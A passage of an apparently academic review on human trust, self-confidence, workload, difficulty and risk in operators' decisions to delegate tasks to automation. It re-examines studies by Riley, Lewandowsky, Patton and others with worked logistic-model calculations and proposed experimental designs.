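In 1997 Riley and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman published a widely known review, *Humans and Automation*. They defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting it. Abuse meant designers or managers automating a job without proper regard for the effect on the people doing it. Parasuraman and Riley accepted that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence use, but concluded that use is difficult to predict because factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

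This conclusion is compatible with the close fit of Lee's model to his plant data. Lee fitted his model to operators he had already watched for many trials, and he gave each of them a separate bias. A designer who wants to know whether next year's pilots will use a new system has no such record and has to guess their biases, which is hard when individuals differ widely.

Interactions between factors are a separate difficulty, because trust, self-confidence and the six other factors named at the start of this section form 28 pairs, and each pair might interact. In an experiment with two levels of workload and two levels of reliability, the effect of workload is the difference between two averages. The interaction is how much that difference changes between the two levels of reliability, and estimating it with the same precision takes about four times as many participants. Riley varied reliability,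 workload and uncertainty within one small task, so he could look for several effects at once, but each additional question left less evidence for answering the others.

A theory with so many inputs is also hard to refute. Low risk, high skill or a lack of fatigue might explain why people use the automation less than expected, and the opposite conditions might explain why they use it more. The trust versus self-confidence rule makes a definite prediction from two ratings, so results can show that it is wrong. Riley's approach can be tested this way only when researchers specify in advance which circumstance will change the choice, in which direction and by how much.

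### Circumstances that act through trust or self-confidence

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a framework that still centres on T − SC, the comparison between how reliable people think the aid is and how reliable they think they are by hand. Task difficulty affects this comparison. Fatigue, boredom, cognitive overhead and the number of other tasks instead affect how much effort people are willing to put into doing the job themselves. In this framework, a tired operator may therefore delegate a task without trusting the machine any more or herself any less.

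A mediation analysis could test Riley's argument if people rated their trust and self-confidence just before each choice. If fatigue still increases automation use among people with the same ratings, it has an effect of its own. If not, it probably worked by changing the ratings, and they wouldn't have to change much. Gawron reports that automation use rose from 35% to 50% under high workload. For the illustrative operator, a rise of about 0.8 of a point in T − SC would produce the same increase.

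Dzindolet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that nearly removed workload and fatigue as factors. Students looked at 200 slides of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. After the last slide, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly selected trials. The work was already done, so neither choice could save them effort. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

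So people can strongly prefer their own performance even when no difference in workload explains it. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of these experiments justified their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves, which matches the rule. Others gave reasons that neither the rule nor Riley's list of circumstances covers, such as feeling that they should earn a reward by their own efforts. Dzindolet and colleagues also suspected that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control. This kind of preference is a manual bias, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to workload or fatigue in experiments where those also vary.

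Risk is the least tested of Riley's main factors, and theory doesn't settle whether it raises or lowers automation use. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards and penalties would make people work harder and use automation less. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But someone with more to lose also has more reason to pick whichever controller she thinks is better. That would raise b and increase automation use among people who trust the machine more than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues could not check their prediction because they had paid participants for correct answers in earlier experiments but had not varied the stakes.

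Engineers adopted the risk factor before anyone had settled these questions. In _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, Raeth and Reising (1998) adapted Lee and Moray's equations for fighter pilots and added a variable for danger, crediting Riley's 1994 work. They wanted a cockpit computer to estimate how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over at each stage of a mission. In their equations, danger changes trust, which then changes the allocation of work. They relied on the literature for this step because the plant experiments took place in what they called benign conditions, and they hoped a later demonstration with military pilots would provide data. Their simulated missions show what the equations imply for a pilot under fire, but the effect of danger in them is an assumption.

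## The case that the partner matters: human and automated partners compared

Riley varied workload, reliability and uncertainty, but the people in his experiments always chose between doing a job themselves and giving it to a machine. People also hand work to colleagues. The formula contains only trust, self-confidence and two constants, so if it describes delegation in general, an operator who trusts a colleague as much as she trusts an automatic controller should be equally willing to hand over to either. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, tested this by changing the partner in a simulated process-control task. Because the task stayed the same, their two experiments are evidence only about whether the rule extends to other partners.

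### The same pump under two descriptions

In the experiment Lee and See describe, participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant and could delegate control of its pump. In one condition they delegated to an automatic controller, and in the other to someone they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions when participants delegated.

People and machines usually perform differently, but the deception kept the partner's performance the same in both conditions. A real colleague might have reacted more slowly than the controller, made different mistakes and improved with practice, and participants could have responded to any of these differences. Because the same controller did the work in both conditions, a reliable difference in delegation has to come from what participants believed about their partner.

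In the first experiment, the relationship between trust and allocation had the same form for both partners, but it was weaker when participants thought the partner was human. Lee and See call the difference in delegation slight. In the formula, a weaker relationship means a smaller b. The table uses the illustrative operator (a = −0.5, b = 0.8), with an invented b of 0.5 for a human partner. Her self-confidence is held fixed, so T − SC changes only with her trust.

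| T − SC | Chance of delegating to automation (b = 0.8) | Chance of delegating to a person (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11% | 18% |
| 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 75% | 62% |

Delegation rises with trust in both the human and automation columns, so the weakest claim of generalization holds for both kinds of partner. The stronger claim, that the same curve applies across settings, fails because the curve changed with the partner even though the plant and the pump stayed the same. Using b from the automation column for a human partner would overestimate how much a colleague's good record encourages operators to rely on him.

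The weaker relationship that Lewandowsky and colleagues found was between allocation and trust, not between allocation and T − SC. If trust matters less with a human partner but self-confidence matters just as much, a single coefficient b for T − SC will not fit, and trust and self-confidence will each need their own coefficient.

Random error in trust ratings could also make their relationship with behaviour look weaker than it is. In a simple linear regression, a true slope of 0.8 appears as 0.72 if 90% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in trust, and as 0.48 if only 60% does. Participants may have found it harder to rate an unseen operator than a controller. They may also have counted qualities such as honesty, which have little to do with running a pump. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* offers some evidence against this second possibility. It summarises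 work by Jian and colleagues (1998), who asked people how closely various words related to trust and got very similar answers for trust in people and trust in automated systems.

### What operators think the partner thinks of them

In their second experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues also tested whether allocation depended on how trustworthy operators thought a human partner would find them. This presumed trustworthiness was crucial when operators believed they were working with a person, but not when they were working with automation. According to Lee and See, operators were more likely to delegate to the supposed human when they thought their own trustworthiness was low.

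Neither of the original ratings measures this. An operator can be sure of her skill with the pump and still suspect that her colleague has noticed only her mistakes. To include it, the formula needs another term:

P(delegation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b(T − SC) + cM)))

M is the operator's presumed trustworthiness, measured in points above or below average, and c is its weight. With automation, c is close to zero, so the formula nearly reduces to the original. With a human partner, c is negative. Suppose c is −0.3 and two operators each have trust equal to self-confidence. The original formula gives both a 38% chance of delegating. With the added term, the chance is about 52% for an operator who thinks her partner rates her two points below average, and about 25% for one who thinks his partner rates him two points above.

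There is good reason to treat presumed trustworthiness and self-confidence as separate, even though people who doubt their own skill probably expect others to doubt it too. Self-confidence is supposed to matter with automated partners as well as human ones, but presumed trustworthiness did not matter with automation.

It is less clear why low presumed trustworthiness should lead to more delegation. An operator who thinks her partner doubts her may hand over the pump so that he can't blame her for the next problem, while one who thinks he respects her may keep control to justify his opinion. The causation could also be reversed, with operators who delegated a lot concluding that their partner must think little of them. An experimenter could test this by randomly telling operators that their partner had rated them highly or poorly, then counting how often they delegated.

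Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that people work together better when they accurately judge how others see them. An operator who wrongly believes that a colleague doubts her will give up work she could have done better herself. Correcting her opinion of him, or of her own skill, would not solve the problem.

Lee and See attribute the difference between human and automated partners to the symmetry of trust between people. Each person is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and adjusts to them, whereas a pump controller has no opinion of its operator. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, a paper on teams of people and automated agents, makes the same point and adds that people find it hard to trust something that can't feel guilt or betrayal. But the asymmetry may not hold for every machine. If a system scored its operator's performance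 and took over when the score fell, she would have reason to care about the score, and c might no longer be close to zero.

### Self-confidence beside a person and beside a machine

When the partner was automation, faults reduced operators' trust abruptly and fault-free running restored it. According to the EUROCONTROL review, self-confidence followed a similar course, even though the review holds that trust and self-confidence have different causes. It suggests that system faults may also lower self-confidence when operators can't easily tell their own effect on the plant from the automation's.

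A fault that lowers both trust and self-confidence gives operators less reason to take back control than one that lowers trust alone. Suppose a fault cuts the illustrative operator's trust from 8 to 5 while her self-confidence stays at 6. T − SC falls from 2 to −1, and her chance of using the automation drops from about 75% to about 21%. If the fault also lowers her self-confidence to 5, T − SC falls only to 0, and her chance of using the automation drops only to 38%. An experimenter who assumed her self-confidence had not changed would wrongly conclude that she was slow to react to a loss of trust.

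The review reports the fall in self-confidence for operators who worked with automation but gives no matching result for those with a supposed human partner. A later experiment suggests that the partner's identity can affect self-confidence even when nothing goes wrong. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes the experiment, in which participants judged the direction of moving dots over hundreds of trials alongside a partner they believed was either a human or a machine. Both partners were computer-generated and performed equally well. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person and varied how consistently the dots moved, which changes confidence but not accuracy. Participants were less confident in their own judgements when they thought the partner was a machine, even when those judgements were correct.

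Under the rule, someone who trusts a person and a machine equally but feels less sure of herself when working with the machine should rely on the machine more, even if her b and a are the same for both. A comparison of partners therefore needs a self-confidence rating for each partner, because one general rating would not show this effect. However, the dot study measured confidence in single judgements made within moments, and an operator's confidence in running a plant may not depend on her partner in the same way.

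### Human and automated aids

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared people and machines as sources of help rather than as controllers. They ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, using a visual detection task. Lee and See report that participants were more likely to neglect automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

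In the first plant experiment, trust had a weaker effect when the partner was human, which is a change in b. The detection experiments depart from the rule in a different way, if stated preferences are a fair guide to trust. People relied on the machine less than their stated preference implied, which looks more like a lower a for automation. Both changes could be real, and they would partly offset each other. With a lower a for automation and a lower b for people, participants with little trust in either partner would rely more on the person, while those with great trust in both might rely more on the machine.

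People don't always treat human partners more leniently than automated ones. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which unmanned ground vehicles explored an office building. Participants worked with two aids, which they believed to be two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. After an aid made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot.

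This doesn't contradict the detection experiments, because someone might follow a person's advice more often than a machine's overall and still abandon it faster after a single error. Ross also found that an unreliable aid changed how reliable the other aid seemed and how much participants relied on it. The size and direction of this effect depended on what kinds of agents the two aids were. The rule can't represent that because it uses one trust rating for one partner.

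In some jobs, people get conflicting advice from a human and a machine. Before a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided in 2002, the automated warning system on one aircraft told its pilot to descend, and he did. The system on the other told its pilot to climb, but an air traffic controller told him to descend, and he followed the controller. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) opens with this accident and describes an experiment on the same kind of conflict.

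In one study, 126 undergraduates had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bomb sites and insurgent activity pointed to one route, while an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. After choosing, participants rated their trust in each source, the risk of the situation and their workload. Those who saw more risk trusted the officer more (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), and those who reported more workload trusted the map less (−0.25). Generally trusting people trusted both sources more.

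These coefficients mean that a participant one standard deviation above average on perceived risk had trust in the officer about a quarter of a standard deviation above average, other things being equal, which is a modest association. The workload result rests on a weak measure, since answers to the workload questions agreed poorly with one another (a reliability of 0.49, against 0.87 or more for the trust scales). Pearson and colleagues also did not report a test of whether risk affected trust in the officer more than trust in the map. That test is needed because two coefficients may not differ significantly even when only one of them is statistically significant.

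An earlier study by Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people relied more on automation when risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues point out that it had only 40 participants, did not measure trust, and may have used human recommendations of uneven quality. They measured trust in their own experiment but did not analyse whether it predicted the route people chose. Comparing the two results therefore can't show whether trust and reliance diverged or the two groups of participants behaved differently.

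Neither study tested the rule, because neither compared trust with participants' confidence in their own judgement. A follow-up study could ask participants to rate the map, the officer and their own ability to pick a route on the same scale, and then check whether they followed whichever they rated highest. Pearson and colleagues used different questionnaires for the map and the officer, and the one for the officer included questions about benevolence and integrity, so the difference between the two scores would mean little.

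### Responsibility, or a partner nobody believed in

Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that responsibility might explain their results. An operator who uses an automatic controller may feel solely responsible for what happens, whereas one who hands the pump to a colleague may feel that they share the responsibility. That would account for the difference in b. If she will take all the blame for what the controller does, she should hand over only when she trusts it. If a colleague will share the blame, she can delegate with less trust, and her trust will predict her choices less well.

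*Exploring the effect of automation failure* cites studies in which people blamed automation for bad outcomes and were reluctant to credit it for good ones. But an operator may blame an automatic controller for ruining a batch of juice and still expect her manager to hold her responsible for using it.

If the explanation is right, the results support Riley's view as much as the view that the partner matters, because responsibility is a circumstance that an employer can change. A company could tell operators that the manufacturer is responsible for the controller's errors, or that they themselves are responsible for a colleague's. An experiment could vary these instructions separately from the partner's identity. If b changed with the instructions but not with the identity, whether the partner was a person or a machine would matter only because responsibility usually differs between the two.

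The other objection is that some participants may have guessed that the supposed human operator was really an automatic controller, since it behaved exactly like one. Those participants should have treated both partners alike, so the experiment would understate the difference between the two conditions. For example, if b were really 0.8 for automation and 0.5 for people, and a third of participants guessed this, the average b in the human condition would be about 0.6.

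Doubt about whether the other operator was real could still create a false difference if it left participants unsure what they were rating and made their trust ratings noisier. It is a much less plausible explanation of the second experiment. Participants who didn't believe the operator was real had little reason to care what he thought of them, yet presumed trustworthiness predicted delegation in the condition where they were supposed to believe he was.

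Even a convincing stranger is also very different from a colleague. Real colleagues talk, complain, refuse work and remember last week's mistakes, so operators have better evidence of how their colleagues see them than the participants had about their partner. But familiarity doesn't guarantee trust. In one simulation trial that the EUROCONTROL review describes, air traffic controllers did not always trust a planned flight path, even when a colleague on their own team had produced it.

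## Do difficulty, workload and risk change the choice on their own?

Under the trust versus self-confidence rule, difficulty can lead people to hand a task to automation only indirectly, mainly by lowering their self-confidence. Riley thought it could also have a direct effect. The early experiments on discretionary automation mostly suggested that difficulty makes no difference to the choice.

That is odd, because people usually depend more on an always-present aid when the task is harder. Patton cites four studies that found this. She suspected that earlier experiments on discretionary automation had missed the effect because they had too few participants or varied too many things at once. She ran three experiments of her own for her doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University.

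### A harder job beside the automated one

For her first experiment, Patton recruited 155 undergraduates to do two jobs at once in a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen, a truck slowly filled with packages, and students had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half, they had four seconds to match a package's barcode to one of four options. They could turn on an alert that told them when to dispatch the truck, and it was right for 13 trucks out of 15. Patton varied the difficulty of the barcode job, which the alert didn't help with, by making the barcodes easy or hard to tell apart.

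Students tried each difficulty level with and without the alert, then chose whether to turn it on for another block. The hard barcodes lowered correct matches from 93% to 81% and correct dispatches from 63% to 57%. Perceived workload rose from 3.33 to 3.55 on a five-point scale. Yet 60% of students turned the alert on in the hard condition and 55% in the easy one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

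Patton's test statistic implies that 50 of the about 143 students in the analysis chose differently in the two conditions. Of these, 29 used the alert only with hard barcodes and 21 only with easy ones. That split is compatible with anything from a fall in use of 4 percentage points with hard barcodes to a rise of 15. The upper figure would match the rise Gawron reports for Riley's students, so this experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of difficulty.

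The comparison also provides little evidence about the indirect effect, because the ratings barely changed. Self-confidence in the truck job was 6.55 out of 10 in the easy condition and 6.33 in the hard one. Trust fell slightly as well, so T − SC rose by less than a tenth of a point. For the illustrative operator (a = −0.5, b = 0.8), that would increase use by less than two percentage points. The students may not have noticed that they were losing trucks because of the difficult barcodes.

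The ratings did differ between students who made different choices. Self-confidence exceeded trust by the most among students who never used the alert, and by the least among those who used it both times. This fits the rule, but Patton collected the ratings after each choice block so that the questions would not influence the choice. A student who had just dispatched trucks unaided might have become more confident as a result.

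On average, students' self-confidence exceeded their trust by about one point, but more than half still used the alert. This suggests that *a* is positive, meaning a bias towards automation. Turning on an alert commits people to very little, since they still dispatch the truck themselves and can ignore a bad warning.

The order of practice also affected use. Average use was 65% among students who first did the task by hand and 51% among those who started with the alert. Patton had predicted the opposite. T − SC was almost identical in the two groups, so the ratings can't explain the difference. She suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert easier to notice.

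### Finding the hostile ship

In the second experiment, Patton made the automated task itself harder. She recruited 51 people online and analyzed data from 50. They steered a ship around a screen with 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. One of these was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing the distance or shadowed it by copying its movements. After 6 to 35 moves, participants had to identify the hostile ship and say what it was doing. A machine-learning aid could outline suspicious ships in yellow or red. Participants did four blocks by hand and four with the aid, then chose on each of eight trials whether to turn it on.

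They used the aid on 52% of trials with 5 ships, 55% with 10, 59% with 15 and 63% with 20. The four levels did not differ significantly in an overall test (p = .13), but Patton then compared 5 ships with 20 and found a significant difference (p = .03). Picking out the two extremes after an inconclusive overall test makes a false positive more likely. But the overall test does not take the order of the levels into account, and the four averages rise in almost a straight line. Her published figures imply that a test for a steady rise would have given a p-value of about .02. Together, these results suggest that difficulty has a small effect.

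The aid also got worse as ships were added, highlighting the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships but only 62% with 20. This could have hidden part of the effect, because participants who noticed should have trusted the aid less, which would have discouraged them from using it on the hardest trials.

Even so, the aid raised accuracy by about as many percentage points with 20 ships as with 5. Accuracy rose from 36% to 54% with 5 ships and from 16% to 35% with 20. People who judged the aid by how many extra answers they got right had no more reason to use it on hard trials, but people who judged it by proportional improvement did, because it more than doubled their accuracy with 20 ships.

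The participants who most needed the aid were no more likely to use it, as De Vries and colleagues had found in route planning. Participants' unaided accuracy did not correlate with how often they used the aid (r = .007), and those it helped most used it only slightly more (r = .20, not significant). Patton told participants whether their final answer was right, but not whether they or the aid had made the mistake.

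Patton treats this experiment as further support for the rule, but the correlation between T − SC and use narrowly missed significance (r = .27, p = .06). With 50 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to .5. Participants also rated their trust and self-confidence only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether they felt less confident on trials with 20 ships. We would need to know that to separate a direct effect from an indirect one.

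### How much of the effect goes through self-confidence

Patton's third experiment came closer to separating them. She recruited 90 people for the ship task, removed four who seemed to make little effort, and collected ratings after each block in which participants could choose the aid. One group worked with 2 ships and then 15, and the other with 28 and then 15. She expected 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28, which would have changed perceived difficulty without changing the task.

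The attempt to change perceived difficulty failed. The two groups rated 15 ships about equally difficult (3.97 and 4.15 out of 5), and the small difference was in the wrong direction. Workload ratings had also gone the wrong way in a pilot study with 30 people, but Patton continued because any difference in perception would have served her purpose. The groups' first choices with 15 ships did not differ reliably either (73% and 80% use). The experiment therefore can't show what happens when only perceived difficulty changes.

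The number of ships had a much clearer effect:

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence (1–5) | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |

Only the first group made choices with 2 ships, and only the second made them with 28, so the clearest comparison is within the first group. Its use rose from 45% with 2 ships to 73% with 15, while trust stayed almost the same (3.20 and 3.21) and self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. The rule predicts more use when self-confidence falls relative to trust. This comparison is a better test of the self-confidence half of the rule than the route-planning experiment, in which manual errors barely changed self-confidence. However, the block with 2 ships always came first, so some of the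 rise in use could reflect practice.

But the number of ships still predicted use when Patton controlled for self-confidence in a logistic regression. The regression estimates how much each variable changes the log-odds of using the aid, which the formula gives as a + b(T − SC). Each extra ship added 0.06, and each extra point of self-confidence subtracted 0.36. Going from 2 ships to 15 added 13 × 0.06 = 0.78 directly, and the 0.88-point fall in self-confidence added 0.88 × 0.36 ≈ 0.32. Together these would raise use from 45% to about 71%, close to the 73% that Patton observed.

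By this estimate, about 70% of the effect of difficulty was direct and 30% went through self-confidence. The split is rough, because the uncertainty in the ship coefficient alone would allow a direct share from a little under half to about 80%.

A noisy measure of self-confidence could make the direct share look too large, because the regression would attribute some of self-confidence's effect to the number of ships. But for noise to account for the whole direct effect, only about 30% of the variation in people's ratings at a given difficulty could reflect real differences in self-confidence, which seems too low. Patton also asked participants how certain they were that they could detect the hostile ship without the aid, and their answers correlated at .89 with their self-confidence ratings. Some of that correlation will come from shared errors, because the two questions were similar and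 asked together, but the ratings were probably not mostly noise.

The regression also assumes that each extra ship has the same effect on the log-odds. If so, the second group's use, which was 80% with 15 ships, should have been about 90% with 28. It was 83%, so the effect seems to level off once the task is hard.

"Direct" here means only that the effect did not go through the self-confidence ratings. An aid that picks out a suspect can eliminate one alternative when there are 2 ships and 14 when there are 15, so people might value it more with 15 ships even if they did not feel overloaded.

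Patton says in her abstract that perceived workload influenced use. Her evidence is that average workload ratings, like average use, rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and then levelled off. Raw accuracy and self-confidence changed in much the same pattern, so the averages can't isolate the effect of workload. In her regressions, the number of ships predicted use, but perceived workload and perceived difficulty did not. The regressions are the stronger evidence, and they suggest that use depended on task load rather than on how busy people felt.

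Difficulty might also change b, the sensitivity of the choice to T − SC. The correlation between T − SC and use was about .3 with 15 or 28 ships but close to zero with 2. If that difference is real, people give less weight to T − SC when the task is easy. But only about 40 people made choices with 2 ships, and Patton found no significant interaction between T − SC and perceived difficulty.

### Misjudging how hard a task is

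Telling people that a task is hard may change their perception of it more than showing them an easier task first. Patton describes an experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010), who told participants that certain trials would be difficult, regardless of how difficult they actually were. Participants then agreed more often with an automated aid. However, the aid was always present, and the researchers did not ask participants how difficult the trials seemed, so the warning could have had its effect in another way, such as by hinting that they should use the aid.

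Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams*, propose that difficulty affects delegation through two well-known biases. People tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. If they compare themselves with machines in the same way, they will delegate too little when a task is easy and too much when it is hard. Li and colleagues suggest reducing overreliance with cognitive aids that make a hard task seem easier.

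This seems to conflict with research that Patton cites, in which people overestimate their performance most on difficult tasks. Both can be true, because someone who gets 3 questions right out of 10 may believe she got 5 and still believe that most people got 7. T − SC depends on how she compares herself with the machine, which a test of her confidence in her own score would not measure.

In Patton's second experiment, participants showed little sign of delegating too much on hard tasks. With 20 ships, they left the aid off on 37% of trials, although using it roughly doubled their accuracy. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) starts from the more general idea that people use discretionary automation badly because they misjudge difficulty, which could explain too little use as well as too much.

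### Aviators with four jobs to automate

Patton's participants were students and online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators monitored a system, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could automate any of these tasks whenever they liked, and were prompted to do so when their performance dropped below a set level.

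Trust ratings did not predict how long aviators used the automation, whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. However, aviators rated their workload higher on average when they followed a prompt (20.8) than when they did not (15.9).

This result is compatible with a direct effect of workload, which would favour Riley over the rule, and with an effect through self-confidence. Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence, so they could not calculate T − SC. The prompts also appeared when an aviator was already doing badly. An aviator who is falling behind will probably feel busy and doubt his ability to catch up, and either could make him accept help.

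The trust result is less surprising given that aviators rated their trust once per trial for the automation as a whole, while their use of it varied greatly by task. They turned it on unprompted in 87% of trials for resource management and 75% for tracking, compared with 37% for communications and 35% for system monitoring. A single rating can't predict these differences between tasks. With only 17 people, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship between trust and use.

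Ranes and colleagues found no effect of task load either, but they compared only two sequences of difficulty, 3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9, where higher numbers mean harder stretches. Both included all three levels, and their averages were 6 and 7.2. Comparing whole trials can't show whether aviators used more automation during the hard stretches, so this is very weak evidence against an effect of task load.

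The automation was 90% accurate in some trials and 70% in others, but this made no detectable difference to how much aviators used it. Using it improved their scores but did not lower their perceived workload, perhaps because they kept checking it. Aviators who have learned that automation doesn't make them feel less busy have less reason to turn it on just because they feel busy.

### Fatigue and the effort of switching

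In an earlier study with a similar mixture of jobs, *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* (Harris, Hancock and colleagues, 1995), participants did report lower workload when the tracking job was automatic. However, their fatigue increased equally during manual and automatic periods. Tired people may still turn automation on because they expect a rest, as some of Riley's participants said they did, but in this study they would have become just as tired with it on.

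Patton reports that Harris and colleagues found no effect of difficulty on the choice to automate, but they tested only 10 people. If 10 people each work at both an easy and a hard level, the effect must be about one standard deviation, which is very large, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their null result is therefore very weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter.

Their finding about training is more useful. People with seven hours of practice switched between manual and automatic tracking, and performed better when they could choose than when they had to stay in one mode. Patton reports that these practiced participants switched more often than people new to the task, partly because switching took less mental effort, which fits the idea of cognitive overhead. Short experiments with novices, including Patton's, may therefore underestimate how much experienced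 operators respond to workload.

Much briefer training can also help. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) returned to the ship task and at first required participants to gather plenty of evidence and use the aid heavily. When participants could choose for themselves, they did less of both but still performed better than they had without the aid.

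People also care about how they work with automation. In *Influence of human-machine interactions and task demand on automation selection and use*, participants repeatedly chose among no automation, a warning, automation that acted alongside them and automation that took over the job. They preferred the types that were best to work with over the most effective type. So someone might refuse to hand over a hard task but gladly accept a warning. Patton's two aids gave only alerts or suggestions, so her estimates of the effect of difficulty may not apply to automation that takes control.

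### Raising the stakes

Experiments on risk have produced conflicting results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) gave participants a route-planning aid and varied the driving hazards in a cover story. Participants relied on the aid less when the hazards were greater. Lyons and Stokes, however, found that reliance increased with risk.

Both results could occur if risk raises b. Suppose higher stakes double the illustrative operator's b from 0.8 to 1.6. If her trust is two points higher than her self-confidence, her chance of using the automation rises from 75% to 94%. If her trust is two points lower, her chance falls from 11% to about 2%. An experimenter would therefore conclude that risk increases reliance if most participants trusted the automation more than themselves, and that it reduces reliance if most trusted it less.

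The best evidence for this comes from Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*. They varied the reliability of an automated aid and the kind of errors it made. They also warned one of two groups that poor performance would make the session longer without extra pay. Trust helped explain how participants responded to the aid's alerts, but only in the warned group. People who face no penalty for mistakes may follow an aid they distrust because it saves effort.

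If that holds for discretionary automation, laboratory studies with no real stakes will tend to underestimate b. But Chancey and colleagues' mediation analysis concerned trust, not T − SC, and their participants responded to an aid's alerts instead of choosing between two modes. The threat of a longer session was also mild compared with the dangers pilots face.

Risk and workload may also interact. Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. This threat had no overall effect on trust, but under high workload the threatened group trusted the automation slightly more. In that case, risk would affect the choice by changing trust ratings rather than on its own.

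### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To test whether difficulty affects the choice directly, an experimenter has to make the task harder without lowering self-confidence. The experimenter might do this by letting participants work by hand, then truthfully comparing their scores with those of a strong or a weak reference group. People who did the hard task and compared well with the weak group might stay as confident as people who did the easy task.

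The table shows what the illustrative operator would do if her trust and self-confidence were equal on the easy task, where she would have a 38% chance of using the automation. If there is a direct effect, it adds 0.8 to *a*. The 0.8 is an invented value.

| How difficulty affects use | Hard task, self-confidence falls by 1 point | Hard task, feedback keeps self-confidence steady |
|---|---|---|
| Directly and through self-confidence | 75% | 57% |
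| Only through self-confidence | 57% | 38% |
| Not at all | 38% | 38% |

The right-hand column tests for a direct effect, because use in that column rises above 38% only if difficulty affects it independently of self-confidence. The middle column helps distinguish an indirect effect from no effect. If self-confidence fell and use did not change, that would be evidence against the rule.

The aid would have to be equally accurate at every level of difficulty, unlike the one in Patton's second experiment. Participants should also meet the easy and hard tasks in random order, and rate their trust and self-confidence before choosing. Patton reasonably worries that such questions influence the choice, so half of the participants could instead answer them after choosing, to see whether the timing matters. The same design could test risk by paying some participants much more for correct answers and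 checking whether a, b or the ratings changed.

If the direct effect were no larger than the 11-point difference between 5 and 20 ships, an experiment with one choice per person would need roughly 310 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experimenter would first need a pilot study to confirm that the feedback changes self-confidence but not trust, because people who learn that they did well might start to trust the machine less.

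## Does trust, self-confidence or their difference do the predicting?

The formula has one coefficient, b, for the difference between trust and self-confidence. A more general version gives each rating its own coefficient:

P(automation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b_T × T + b_SC × SC)))

The trust versus self-confidence rule is the special case in which b_SC equals −b_T, so gaining a point of trust has exactly the same effect as losing a point of self-confidence. Statisticians call this a restricted model because choosing one coefficient fixes the other. Lee and Moray's 1994 equation, reprinted in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023), has the same restriction because it contains T − SC but no separate terms for T and SC.

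A correlation between T − SC and use doesn't show that both ratings matter. Suppose self-confidence correlates with use at −.40 and trust is uncorrelated with both. If the two ratings have equal variance, T − SC will still correlate with use at .28, because it contains self-confidence. T − SC assumes that the two ratings have equal and opposite weights, and to test that assumption researchers have to estimate each weight separately.

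### The weights in Patton's data

Patton did this in her third experiment, in which people could turn on an aid that helped them find a hostile ship. Her logistic regression also included perceived workload and perceived difficulty. Each extra point of trust added 0.39 (standard error 0.18) to the log-odds of using the aid, and each extra point of self-confidence subtracted 0.53 (standard error 0.14).

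Self-confidence looks like the stronger influence, but the two weights are not reliably different in size. If the rule is right, they should add up to zero, but they add up to −0.14. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the sum is √(0.18² + 0.14²), or about 0.23, which gives a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.31. The data are therefore compatible with weights of equal size and with self-confidence counting several times as much as trust. Patton would have needed about 20 times as many people as the 86 she analysed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.14.

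Even that interval is probably too narrow. Each person made choices in three blocks, and Patton reports that trust correlated with use at .12, with a p-value of .04. With 86 independent observations, the p-value would be about .27, so she must have treated each block as a separate observation. If she did the same in the regression, its standard errors are too small, because one person's choices tend to be similar across blocks.

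The correlations changed with the number of ships:

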